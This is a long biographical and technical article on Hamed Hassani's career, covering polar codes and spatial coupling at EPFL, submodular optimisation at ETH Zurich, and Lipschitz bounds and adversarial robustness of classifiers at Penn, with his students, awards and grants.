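# Hamed Hassani's career, from coding theory at EPFL to robust machine learning at Penn

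## Positions, research groups and awards

Hamed Hassani is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia. He started in coding theory, the study of how to send data reliably over noisy links, and earned his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He moved into machine learning as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich. At Penn he has worked on optimisation, the robustness of neural networks and, since 2023, the safety of language models and the robots they control.

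### The fields he works in

Information theory is the mathematics of communication. Its basic object is the noisy channel, such as a radio link, which alters some of the symbols sent through it. A sender protects a message with a code, a rule for adding redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. For example, if a channel randomly flips 11 percent of bits, the sender can transmit each bit three times and the receiver can take a majority vote. This reduces the error rate to about 3.4 percent, but the message takes three times as long to send. More repetition reduces errors further but makes transmission even slower.

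Claude Shannon, who founded the field in 1948, proved that reliable communication does not require this much redundancy. Every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which data can be sent with an error probability as small as desired. The channel in the example has a capacity of about one half, so with a good enough code the sender needs only slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit, however low the error probability must be. Shannon's proof showed that such codes exist but gave no practical way to build one. Coding theorists spent the following decades looking for codes that come close to capacity and can be decoded quickly, and Hassani's doctoral work was part of that search.

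In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, such as photographs of road signs into "stop" and "give way". Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when chance or an adversary changes its input. For example, fog might obscure a camera's view, or an adversary might alter a few pixels to make the classifier mistake a stop sign for something else. A model that performs well under average noise can still fail badly when an adversary chooses the most harmful change.

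### From Tehran to Philadelphia

Hassani's curriculum vitae lists bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering (2002–2007) and mathematics (2004–2007) from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. He went to EPFL in 2008 and joined the Communication Theory Laboratory of Rüdiger Urbanke, who supervised his doctorate jointly with Nicolas Macris. His thesis, *Polarization and Spatial Coupling: Two Techniques to Boost Performance*, passed in September 2013, according to EPFL's *Appointment of Hamed Hassani as Assistant Professor at UPenn* (2016). It concerned polar codes and spatial coupling. Polar codes turn many copies of a noisy channel into some that are nearly perfect and others that are nearly useless, and send data only over the nearly perfect ones. Spatial coupling links copies of a system in a chain so that solving an easy end helps to solve the rest. Both techniques came from coding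 theory, but Hassani argued that they were just as fundamental to computer science and statistical physics.

From 2014 to 2016 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Andreas Krause's Learning & Adaptive Systems group at ETH Zurich. He kept up his earlier subject there, teaching the information theory course in the springs of 2015 and 2016. Late in 2015 he spent two months as a visiting scholar in the electrical engineering and mathematics departments at Princeton. Penn had appointed him by the end of 2016, but he first spent January to June 2017 as a research fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, in its programme on the foundations of machine learning.

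Hassani joined Penn as an assistant professor in July 2017, primarily in electrical and systems engineering, with a secondary post in computer and information science. In January 2021 he added another secondary post in the statistics and data science department of the Wharton School, Penn's business school. Penn promoted him to associate professor in all three departments in July 2023. Since June 2025 he has also been a visiting faculty researcher at Google Research in New York. His Penn homepage still listed these posts in July 2026.

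### The group at Penn

Hassani's most frequent collaborator at Penn is George Pappas, who works in the same department on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback. Pappas co-authored about 25 of the 109 conference papers in Hassani's CV, all of them from 2019 or later. The two also shared a grant from the National Science Foundation. *Rethinking Communication and Control for Low-Latency, High-Reliability IoT Devices*, by Pappas, Hassani and Ribeiro, is about a controller that has to run a physical system over an error-prone wireless link, where a late measurement can do as much damage as a wrong one.

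Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at Wharton, has worked with Hassani since 2020 on the trade-offs of making classifiers robust and on measuring a model's uncertainty. Eric Wong, of Penn's computer science department, joined Hassani for the work on language models. Two other regular co-authors, Amin Karbasi and Aryan Mokhtari, are from outside Penn and work on optimisation, the search for the best choice under constraints. Karbasi first published with Hassani and Krause in 2015, and Mokhtari has written with Hassani since 2018. Hassani, Karbasi and Mokhtari wrote *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a book on a family of optimisation algorithms, with four others.

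Some of Hassani's collaborations began before he changed fields and continued afterward. Ramtin Pedarsani wrote with him on the construction of polar codes in 2011 and later on federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Marco Mondelli, a co-author on polar codes from 2013, was still publishing with him in 2024, on autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress data.

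By July 2025, six doctoral students had graduated from the group and two postdoctoral researchers had left. Hassani lists the next job for all but one of them.

| Name | Time in the group | Work with Hassani | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Barreras | Doctorate, 2017–2022 | Matching the nodes of two networks | Postdoc with Duncan Watts at Penn |
| Mohammad Fereydounian | Doctorate, 2017–2023 | Codes for very noisy channels; private averaging | Not given |
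| Arman Adibi | Doctorate, 2018–2023 | Optimisation with diminishing returns | Postdoc at Princeton |
| Alexander Robey | Doctorate, 2019–2024 | Robust training; attacks on language models and robots | Postdoc at Carnegie Mellon |
| Xinmeng Huang | Doctorate, 2020–2024 | Learning across many machines; safety training of language models | Research scientist at Citadel |
| Donghwan Lee | Doctorate, 2020–2024 | Tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Quantitative analyst at Jump Trading |
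| Aritra Mitra | Postdoc | Learning among many machines, some of them hostile | Assistant professor at North Carolina State |
| Zebang Shen | Postdoc | Optimisation and generative models | Research scientist at ETH Zurich |

Robey matters most for the group's later work. His papers with Hassani began with the mathematics of neural networks in 2019, then turned to jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model produce what its safety training should prevent) and later to robots.

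Seven more students were working towards doctorates in July 2025. Eric Lei, who arrived in 2020, studies data compression with neural networks, the topic closest in the group to coding theory, Hassani's original subject. Behrad Moniri works on the theory of how networks learn features. Sima Noorani, Shayan Kiyani and Sunay Joshi have published with Hassani on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers containing the true one with a chosen probability. Mahdi Sabbaghi and Davis Brown work on jailbreaking and the misuse of language models. Brown was previously a research scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for several years. In 2026 the ASSET Center, Penn's centre for trustworthy AI, named Kiyani as one of twelve doctoral students with fellowships from Amazon Web Services.

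Hassani also holds posts in two NSF-funded research institutes that span several universities. He has led the Penn site of EnCORE, the Institute for Emerging CORE Methods in Data Science, since it opened in October 2022. Its other members are the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California's campuses in San Diego and Los Angeles. The grant covers robust decisions under uncertainty, optimisation that does better than worst-case guarantees, and algorithms for data that are sensitive or keep changing, with health among the intended uses, according to the abstract reproduced in the procurement database HigherGov. In 2025 he became co-lead of the foundations section at TILOS, the AI Institute for Learning-enabled Optimization at Scale, whose members are Penn, MIT, Yale, UC San Diego and UT Austin.

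### Awards and grants

Hassani's first major prize was the Thomas M. Cover Dissertation Award, for his thesis. The Information Theory Society of the IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers, set up the award in 2013 to recognize an outstanding dissertation each year on the mathematical foundations of the information sciences. EPFL reported in *Hamed Hassani wins the 2014 Thomas M. Cover Dissertation Award* (2014) that he was the first winner. A year later, a paper he wrote with Mondelli and Urbanke on how the performance of polar codes changes with their length won the student paper award at the society's annual symposium. Mondelli was the student and Hassani the senior author.

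Hassani then received three grants for young researchers at Penn. One, in 2018, came from the NSF's Research Initiation Initiative in computer science (CRII), which helps junior researchers start their own research programmes. About 55 to 60 people a year receive a CRII grant, according to Abu-Zahra's *ISI talented early career researchers recognized again by NSF*. The NSF's CAREER award is better known and has more demanding criteria. It goes to early-career faculty who show promise as role models in both research and education, according to *2021 CAREER Award Recipient*, a notice from Penn's GRASP robotics laboratory about one of Hassani's colleagues.

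The best-documented of the three grants came from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research. It chose 42 projects from more than 220 proposals and gave each $450,000 over three years, according to its *AFOSR awards grants to 42 scientists, engineers through Young Investigator Research Program*. Hassani's project was "Data Acquisition in Dynamic Environments: A Submodular Perspective". A submodular function is a function of sets with diminishing returns, meaning that an added item is worth less the more items the set already has. Sensors follow this pattern because a tenth camera in a room reveals less than the second did.

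Sources disagree on the dates of two of these grants. Hassani's CV lists the Air Force grant under 2019 and the CAREER award under 2020, while his homepage lists both under 2019. The organisers of an event at Yale's institute for the foundations of data science (FDS) put both in 2020 in their speaker biography. The Air Force grant dates from 2019. Its call for proposals has a 2019 number, and Michigan State University announced the award of another researcher on the same list of winners, the physicist Mohammad Maghrebi, on 10 December 2019 (Osowski, 2019, *College of Natural Science professor receives prestigious award*). The CAREER award could date from either 2019 or 2020. It may have been decided in 2019 and funded from 2020, which would explain both dates, but that is only a guess.

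In 2020 Hassani also received a Rising Star Faculty Award from the chipmaker Intel, which supports university researchers early in their careers.

The Information Theory Society honoured him twice in 2023. One honour was its James L. Massey Award for young scholars, for which judges give equal weight to research and teaching (IEEE Information Theory Society, *James L. Massey Research & Teaching Award for Young Scholars*). The winner receives $1,000 and a plaque. Candidates may be no more than ten years past their highest degree on 1 January of the award year, so 2023 was the last year in which Hassani could have won. His teaching included Statistics for Data Science, a course that has drawn more than 250 participants, and the society had made him a Distinguished Lecturer for 2022–23.

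The second honour was the 2023 Joint Paper Award, which the IEEE Information Theory Society and the IEEE Communications Society give to outstanding papers from the previous three calendar years. The IEEE Information Theory Society (2023) listed one winner, a paper on keeping data fresh that Hassani wrote with Xingran Chen, Konstantinos Gatsis and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti.

*Age of Information in Random Access Channels* (Chen, Gatsis and colleagues, 2019) studies many sensors that report to one receiver over a shared radio channel. If two sensors transmit in the same time slot, their packets collide and both are lost. The age of information is the time since a sensor generated the newest packet that the receiver has from it. It grows by one with every slot and drops when a fresher packet arrives. Under slotted ALOHA, a classic scheme in which sensors transmit at random without coordinating,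 at most 1/e of the slots (about 37 percent) deliver a packet. While the sensors together produce fewer packets than that, ALOHA is close to optimal in a large network, but above that rate the age climbs. Chen and colleagues propose that each sensor calculate how much its latest packet would lower the receiver's age, and transmit only if this gain exceeds a threshold. In a large network with plenty of new packets, the average age in slots is then about e/2, or 1.36, multiplied by the number of sensors, which is half the lowest age that ALOHA reaches at any rate. With 100 sensors, that is roughly 136 slots instead of 272. The threshold helps because it makes deliveries more regular. If the receiver gets a packet from a sensor exactly every 100 slots, its data is about 50 slots old on average, whereas with random gaps of the same mean length it is about 100 slots old. In simulation, a threshold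 that adapts from slot to slot reduced the multiplier further, to about 1. No scheme in which sensors cannot listen before they transmit can get it below 0.88.

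## Polar codes at EPFL and the turn to learning at ETH Zurich

Hassani began his doctorate in 2008, the year Erdal Arıkan's *Channel polarization* (2008) described a new way to build codes that reach capacity. The method works for any channel that carries bits and treats 0 and 1 alike (a symmetric channel), and encoding or decoding a block of N bits takes only about N log N operations.

### Polarisation, step by step

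The method is easiest to follow on an erasure channel, which sometimes erases a bit but never flips one, and the receiver knows when a bit is missing. If the channel erases half of all bits, its capacity is one half.

The sender has two bits, u₁ and u₂, and transmits the sum u₁ + u₂ (where 1 + 1 counts as 0), followed by u₂. The receiver works out u₁ first, which requires both symbols. Both arrive only a quarter of the time, so u₁ has an erasure rate of 0.75. Once the receiver knows u₁, it can recover u₂ from either symbol, by reading u₂ directly or by subtracting u₁ from the sum. The receiver loses u₂ only when both symbols are erased, so u₂ has an erasure rate of 0.25, and the two identical channels have become one worse channel and one better one.

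A channel with erasure rate z splits into two sub-channels with rates 1 − (1 − z)² and z², which are 0.75 and 0.25 when z is 0.5. A second step splits 0.75 into 0.9375 and 0.5625, and 0.25 into 0.4375 and 0.0625. The average stays at 0.5 after any number of steps. A third step produces eight sub-channels, with erasure rates ranging from 1/256 to 255/256.

As the steps continue, almost every sub-channel ends up close to 0 or 1. Because the average does not change, half of them end up near 0. The sender puts data on those and sets the rest to values the receiver knows in advance, usually zeros. The code's rate therefore approaches the capacity, one half. The receiver decodes the bits one at a time, using each result to decode the next, a procedure called successive cancellation.

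Polar codes are now part of the 5G mobile standard. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Sub-4.7 Scaling Exponent of Polar Codes* that polar codes still lag behind low-density parity-check codes, the other family in the standard, at short lengths.

### How the length grows near capacity

Arıkan proved that polar codes reach capacity as the block length goes to infinity, but did not show how fast. In his 2013 thesis, *Polarization and Spatial Coupling*, Hassani studied that speed and the effects of imprecise arithmetic and of an unknown channel. Arıkan was on the jury for the thesis defense.

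To measure the speed, coding theorists fix an acceptable error probability and let the rate R approach the capacity C. If the necessary block length grows like (1/(C − R))^μ, then μ is the code's scaling exponent. *Binary Linear Codes with Optimal Scaling* (Fazeli, Mondelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple reason why no code can have an exponent below 2. A channel that erases each bit with probability one half erases an average of 5,000 bits in a block of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The erased share varies by about half a percentage point from block to block, so the code needs a safety margin of about that size, and halving the margin requires a block four times as long.

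Polar codes need more than this because, after any finite number of steps, some sub-channels are neither reliable enough for data nor useless. In *Finite-Length Scaling for Polar Codes*, Hassani, Alishahi and Urbanke (2013) studied how quickly the share of these sub-channels shrinks. For the erasure channel, they calculated that each doubling of the code length multiplies this share by about 0.826. Halving the gap to capacity therefore takes 3.627 doublings, which makes the code about 12 times as long. Cutting the gap to a tenth makes it about 4,200 times as long, compared with 100 times for the best possible codes.

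The figure of 3.627 is a numerical estimate that assumes the undecided share settles into steady exponential decay. For their proofs, the three authors tracked the average of z(1 − z) over all sub-channels, which is zero when every sub-channel is perfect or useless. In the example above, this average falls from 0.25 to 0.1875 after one step and to about 0.152 after two. The first step on any erasure channel removes at most a quarter of the average, which implies an exponent of at least 2.4. After ten steps, each further step leaves at least 82.39 percent, which raises the lower bound to 3.579.

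This bound holds for all symmetric channels, because the erasure channel splits further apart in a single step than any other channel of the same capacity. It holds only if the error probabilities of the sub-channels in use add up to less than a fixed value, which is stricter than requiring a small error probability for the whole block. Hassani and colleagues argue that the two conditions are close in practice.

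They also proved an upper bound of 6. Using another test function, they showed that the undecided share falls at least as fast as 2^(−0.202n) after n steps. This contributes 1/0.202, or about 5, to the exponent, and the extra steps needed to make the good sub-channels reliable enough add 1. With an exponent of 6, halving the gap would require 64 times the length. The bound was loose, but it established that the length grows polynomially. Another group independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time. In *Arıkan meets Shannon* (2019), Guruswami, Riazanov and Ye still called polar codes the only efficiently decodable family known to reach capacity with a finite exponent.

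Mondelli, Hassani and Urbanke then removed the extra 1 and lowered the upper bound to 4.714 in *Unified Scaling of Polar Codes* (2015), which won the student prize. For the erasure channel, they proved an upper bound of 3.639, very close to the numerical estimate. The general bound stood for seven years until Wang and colleagues reduced it to 4.63.

### Larger kernels

A better decoder seemed like one way to shorten the codes. According to *Quantized Polar Code Decoders* (2019), the best current systems keep a list of candidate messages instead of committing to each bit at once. This helps considerably in practice, but Mondelli, Hassani and Urbanke proved that a list of any fixed size leaves the exponent unchanged, even if the decoder always picks the most likely message.

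The alternative is to change the basic step, in which Arıkan mixes two bits at a time with a 2 × 2 matrix called the kernel. In his thesis Hassani gave evidence that much larger binary kernels could bring the exponent down to 2 on the erasure channel, and he later proved it with Fazeli, Mondelli and Alexander Vardy. They picked an ℓ × ℓ kernel at random from all the invertible ones. When ℓ is large, the i-th of the ℓ sub-channels is nearly perfect if the original erasure rate is below i/ℓ and nearly useless if it is above. Only about √ℓ of them, those with i/ℓ close to the actual rate, are in between. Each step thus makes the code ℓ times as long and divides the share of in-between sub-channels by roughly √ℓ, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

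Fazeli and colleagues proved this only for the binary erasure channel. The kernel must also be very large. An exponent of 2 + δ requires a kernel size ℓ on the order of exp(1/δ^1.01), or about 28,000 for an exponent of 2.1, ignoring constants. Decoding complexity can grow like 2^ℓ for a general kernel, so the proof is evidence of what polar codes can do in principle rather than a practical design.

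Guruswami and colleagues, who credit this work with spurring their own, extended the result to every symmetric channel with binary input. An erasure channel splits into more erasure channels, but other channels change form at each step, so the group chose a separate kernel for each intermediate channel.

| Codes and channel | Scaling exponent | Growth in length when the gap halves |
|---|---|---|
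| Best possible codes | 2 | 4 times |
| Polar codes with a 64 × 64 kernel, erasure channel (partly simulated) | 2.87 | About 7 times |
| Arıkan's polar codes, erasure channel (numerical estimate) | 3.627 | About 12 times |
| Arıkan's polar codes, any symmetric channel (upper bound from 2022) | At most 4.63 | About 25 times |

### Coarse arithmetic and unknown channels

A successive decoder computes with real numbers that express how likely each bit is to be 0 or 1. A chip has to round these numbers, and an early mistake can corrupt every bit decoded after it. In *Polar Codes*, Hassani and Urbanke (2012) found that rounding does surprisingly little harm. They studied a decoder that uses only three messages: "0", "1" and "unknown".

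The third message, "unknown", is essential. If a channel flips 11 percent of bits, two independent reports of the same bit agree on the right value 79.2 percent of the time, agree on the wrong value 1.2 percent of the time, and conflict the other 19.6 percent. When they conflict, the decoder passes on "unknown". A decoder with only "0" and "1" has to guess, which raises its error rate to 11 percent, the same as with one report. Such a decoder cannot communicate reliably at any positive rate. With three messages, it reaches a sizeable fraction of capacity, and almost all of it on channels whose capacity is close to 1. To come within δ of capacity, c log₂(1/δ) bits of precision are enough, where c is the same constant for every channel. Halving the gap therefore takes only c more bits per number. This matters for hardware because memory is usually the main bottleneck in fast decoders.

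The thesis also dealt with finding the good sub-channels. On the erasure channel this takes only simple arithmetic, but on other channels the number of possible outputs grows rapidly with each step, so designers have to approximate. The IEEE Information Theory Society credited Hassani with modifying an existing algorithm for this task and proving that the modified version stays efficient and loses no rate in the limit of long blocks.

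Polar codes did less well on unknown channels. The set of good sub-channels depends on the channel, so a sender who does not know which of two channels is in use can rely only on sub-channels that are good for both. In *The Compound Capacity of Polar Codes*, Hassani, Korada and Urbanke (2009) proved that this restriction generally lowers the achievable rate, however long the code. The loss occurs, for example, when the two channels are a bit-flipping channel and an erasure channel that both have capacity one half, according to *Universal Polar Codes for More Capable and Less Noisy Channels and Sources* (2013).

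The problem comes from the successive decoder, since the same codes work on all these channels with an optimal decoder, which is too slow to use. Hassani and Urbanke (2013), in *Universal Polar Codes*, therefore kept the fast decoder and changed the code. In one of their two schemes, they stack N polar blocks of length N, shifting each one place to the right of the block below. A full column then contains each of the N positions exactly once. On any channel of capacity C, the receiver can decode about NC bits of the column and recover the rest with a Reed–Solomon code, which fills in erasures. The scheme again lengthens the block, this time by a factor on the order of N log₂(N)/ε, where ε is the gap to capacity. For N = 1,024 and a gap of 0.1, that factor is about 100,000.

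### Spatial coupling

The second half of the thesis applied spatial coupling to computer science. Solving a K-SAT problem means finding true or false values for many variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each involving K variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true". Random K-SAT problems have a threshold number of constraints per variable, below which one can almost certainly satisfy all but a negligible fraction of the constraints and above which one cannot. Somewhat below this threshold, the solutions break up into a huge number of separate clusters, which is thought to make them hard to find.

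In *Threshold Saturation in Spatially Coupled Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Hassani, Macris and Urbanke (2011) placed L copies of a constraint satisfaction problem in a row. Each constraint draws its variables at random from its own position and the next w − 1 positions, which links neighbouring copies. Variables near the ends appear in fewer constraints, so the problem is easier there. A solution can grow inwards from the ends, as ice spreads through supercooled water from a seed crystal.

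For K-SAT and graph colouring, they proved that a very long chain has the same satisfiability threshold as a single copy. They also found that the clustering threshold rises towards the satisfiability threshold as w and L grow, but they calculated this with methods from statistical physics and did not fully prove it.

Because the chain has the same threshold as a single copy, any density at which an algorithm provably solves the chain is also below the single copy's threshold, even if the algorithm fails on the single copy at that density. Hassani used simple algorithms such as unit clause propagation, which sets a variable as soon as a constraint leaves only one possible value. For 3-SAT and colouring with three colours, he obtained better lower bounds on the threshold than any in the literature. He took this method to ETH Zurich, and in 2016 he, Dimitris Achlioptas, Macris and Urbanke presented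 *Bounds for Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems via Spatial Coupling* at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms.

### Submodular functions at ETH Zurich and Berkeley

Much of Hassani's new work in Krause's group concerned choosing a few items from many, such as sensors to install or tests to run. In many of these problems, the value of the chosen set is a submodular function f, meaning that f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B) whenever B contains A and x is not in B.

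For example, suppose a city can install two of three cameras. Camera M covers streets 1 to 4, camera L covers streets 1, 2 and 5, and camera R covers streets 3, 4 and 6. L adds three streets on its own, but only street 5 after M. A greedy planner, who takes the camera with the largest gain at each step, picks M first and ends with five streets, while L and R together cover all six. The greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value when adding items never decreases f and the only limit is on the number of items. This is a classic result from the 1970s.

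Hassani's CV lists several papers from this period on related questions. With Yuxin Chen, Karbasi and Krause, he studied when choosing tests greedily is close to optimal (*Sequential Information Maximization*, 2015). In *Sampling From Probabilistic Submodular Models* (2015), he, Alkis Gotovos and Krause worked out when a simple random procedure can quickly draw sets with probabilities that depend on a submodular function. In *Fast and Provably Good Seedings for K-Means* (2016), he, Olivier Bachem, Mario Lucic and Krause used a short random walk through the data to replace a slow way of choosing the starting centres for k-means, a method that groups data around k centres.

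In 2017, the year of his stay in Berkeley, Hassani published *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* with Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Karbasi. They worked with continuous versions of these problems, choosing amounts or probabilities instead of whole items. For example, if the city installs each camera independently with probability two-thirds, it covers 4.89 streets on average. This average is a smooth function F of the probabilities, so one can increase it in small steps along its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. But this method can get stuck at a point x where no small permitted move increases F, although a much better point y exists elsewhere.

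Hassani and his coauthors proved that any such x still achieves at least half the optimum if F is never negative, never decreases and has diminishing returns in every direction. Let x ∨ y take the larger of the two values in each coordinate and x ∧ y the smaller. Diminishing returns imply that F(x ∨ y) + F(x ∧ y) − 2F(x) is no larger than the gain that the gradient at x predicts for a move to y. At a sticking point that predicted gain is zero or negative, so 2F(x) is at least F(x ∨ y) + F(x ∧ y), which is at least F(y), even when y is the optimum. The method also works when each gradient is only a noisy estimate from a sample of the data, as is usual in machine learning.

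Half the optimum is less than the 63 percent that the greedy method guarantees. Mokhtari, Hassani and Karbasi matched that figure in *Conditional Gradient Method for Stochastic Submodular Maximization: Closing the Gap* (2018). Their algorithm starts from zero and repeatedly takes a small step towards the permitted point that looks best according to a running average of past gradients. The averaging gradually cancels the noise, and the result comes as close as desired to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the optimum.

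## Guarantees for neural networks, developed with George Pappas at Penn

At Penn, Hassani turned from protecting messages against noise to protecting classifiers against changes in their input. He did much of this work with George Pappas and Alexander Robey, a doctoral student he and Pappas co-supervised. They wanted guarantees, which are provable statements about a network. Each guarantee rests on an assumption, and its value depends largely on how often that assumption holds.

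### Why a small change can flip the answer

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 numbers. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size but different signs. If random noise shifts every number up or down by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves about 55 times as far as a single shift would move it (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). An adversary who knows the weights can choose the direction of every shift so that the effects add up, which moves the score 3,072 times as far as a single shift would. The worst change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same size. Deep networks are more complicated, but they behave much like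 weighted sums when the input changes only slightly.

In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the adversary may change each color value in an image by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. Robey, Chamon and colleagues found in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) that a network with ordinary training classified 94.4 percent of unaltered images correctly, but only 1.3 percent under attack.

The standard remedy is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each image and trains the network on the altered version. In his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, posted online in 2025, Robey (2024) writes that the search may miss the worst change, so a network can seem more robust than it is. He adds that adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

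### Bounding sensitivity with LipSDP

One way to avoid the search is to prove that no small change to the input can change the network's answer. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by m. The smallest output change that closes this gap lowers the first score and raises the second by m/2 each, which moves the output a distance of m/√2. If the input moves less than m/(√2·L), the output cannot move that far and the answer stays the same. With a gap of 2 and a proven upper bound of 10 on L, this safe radius is about 0.14. Lowering the proven bound to 5 doubles the radius.

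No known algorithm computes L quickly for every network, so researchers look for upper bounds. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. This bound can be much too high. For example, the function |x| is a small network, relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2. The last layer adds two numbers and also has norm √2. The product is 2, although |x| never changes by more than x does. The product would be exact only if both layers could stretch the same change by their maximum factors, which is impossible in this network.

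*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called LipSDP that removes much of this excess. It relies on the fact that when the input to a relu changes, any change in its output is in the same direction and no larger. If the input changes by u and the output by v, then v(u − v) is never negative.

In the example, let x change by d, and let the outputs of the two relus change by p and q. Their inputs change by d and −d, so neither p(d − p) nor q(−d − q) can be negative. The following identity holds for any d, p and q:

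d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q)

No term on the right can be negative, so the total change in output, p + q, is never larger in size than d. This proves a bound of 1, which is the true value.

LipSDP automates this kind of proof. It attaches a weight to each neuron's inequality and searches for the weights that prove the smallest bound. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local one.

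Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with two other methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on networks with five hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. LipSDP gave tighter bounds than both. CPLip's running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip uses an approximation that can fall below the true Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

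The main limitation of LipSDP is that it becomes slow on large networks. For a network with one hidden layer, the computation took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a network of 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into groups of five layers and multiplying the groups' bounds, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser.

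*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by Xue, Lindemann and colleagues including Hassani, Pappas and Robey, presents a faster way to solve the same problem. Each layer connects only to the next, so most entries of LipSDP's large matrix are zero. Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, replaces the condition on this matrix with conditions on many small ones, each covering neighbouring layers, and gives exactly the same bound. They tested it on random networks with up to 50 layers of up to 50 neurons. It was much faster than LipSDP on networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not necessarily on those with ten or fewer.

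Both papers also included versions that linked pairs of neurons to get tighter bounds, but these versions were wrong. They treated the difference between two neurons as if it followed the same rule as a single neuron. If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0, the inputs change equally, but the first output rises by 1 while the second stays at 0. Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021. Xue and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, in general, only the version with a separate inequality for each neuron gives a valid bound. They had reported that linking neurons tightened their bounds at least tenfold, but those tighter figures are not guaranteed to hold.

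Researchers still use the corrected method as a reference point. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) present it in the single-neuron form and conclude that such methods give much stronger guarantees than quick estimates but require considerably more computation.

The guarantee holds only for changes that are small in Euclidean distance. If an adversary may shift each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε, the image can move by 28ε, so the safe change per pixel is 28 times smaller than the safe radius. The answer stays the same within that radius, though it may still be wrong, and it may or may not change beyond it.

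### When robustness costs accuracy

Fazlyab and colleagues noticed that the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy both fell as they trained networks against larger changes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, working without Pappas, investigated whether a better classifier could avoid such a loss. They chose a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points around a mean.

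In one dimension, suppose class A is centred at 1 and class B at −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Only 20 percent of the points belong to A, and an adversary may move any point by 0.5. The classifier answers "A" above some threshold. By their formulas, the best threshold for ordinary accuracy is 0.69, which gives an error rate of 11.2 percent without an attack and 20.8 percent under attack. Always answering "B" would do slightly better under attack, with an error rate of 20 percent. The best threshold for robustness, 1.39, reduces the error under attack to 18.6 percent but raises the ordinary error to 13.7 percent.

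The threshold moves because the adversary in effect pulls the two means closer together, to 0.5 and −0.5. A point's position is then weaker evidence of its class, so the classifier should rely more on B being more common. If both classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0 with or without an adversary, although attacks still cause more errors.

Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict, even a deep network with unlimited training data. An attack expands the region of misclassified points by ε in every direction. Among all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud, one with a flat boundary gains the fewest points when it expands this way. A flat boundary is therefore always at least as good as a complicated one, which leaves only its position to choose.

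In one of their examples with three classes, the middle class makes up 30 percent of the points, yet a classifier that never predicts it is more robust than the one with the best ordinary accuracy.

These results depend on the Gaussian clouds, which real photographs do not form. Unequal class sizes also cannot explain the ten points lost on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are the same size. The theorem proves that a conflict can be unavoidable, but the loss on any particular dataset may have other causes, including the training method.

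### Robustness to most changes

Under the worst-case standard, a classifier fails on an image if even one permitted change to the image makes it wrong. In 2022, Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani proposed a weaker standard called probabilistic robustness, under which the classifier succeeds on an image if it is right for at least a share 1 − ρ of all permitted changes. With ρ = 0.01, it must be right for at least 99 percent of them.

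Meeting this standard sacrifices much less accuracy when images have many dimensions. Suppose the two Gaussian classes now have 3,072 dimensions, and a change is chosen at random from all those of length up to ε. Only the part of the change that points towards the boundary does harm. For 99 percent of changes, this part is less than about 4 percent of ε, because the rest of the change goes in other directions. Robey and colleagues proved that as the number of dimensions grows, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

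To train such a classifier, they try random changes to each image and reduce the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of those changes, such as the worst ten of 100 when ρ = 0.1. This average is a standard measure of risk in finance and is easier to minimise than the exact share of failures. The method takes considerably less computing than adversarial training.

Their main experiment compared it with nine other methods on CIFAR-10, including two forms of adversarial training, PGD and DALE. PGD repeatedly adjusts each image in the direction that increases the loss. DALE, which Robey developed with Luiz Chamon, Pappas, Hassani and Alejandro Ribeiro in 2021, adds randomness to this search and treats ordinary accuracy as a constraint.

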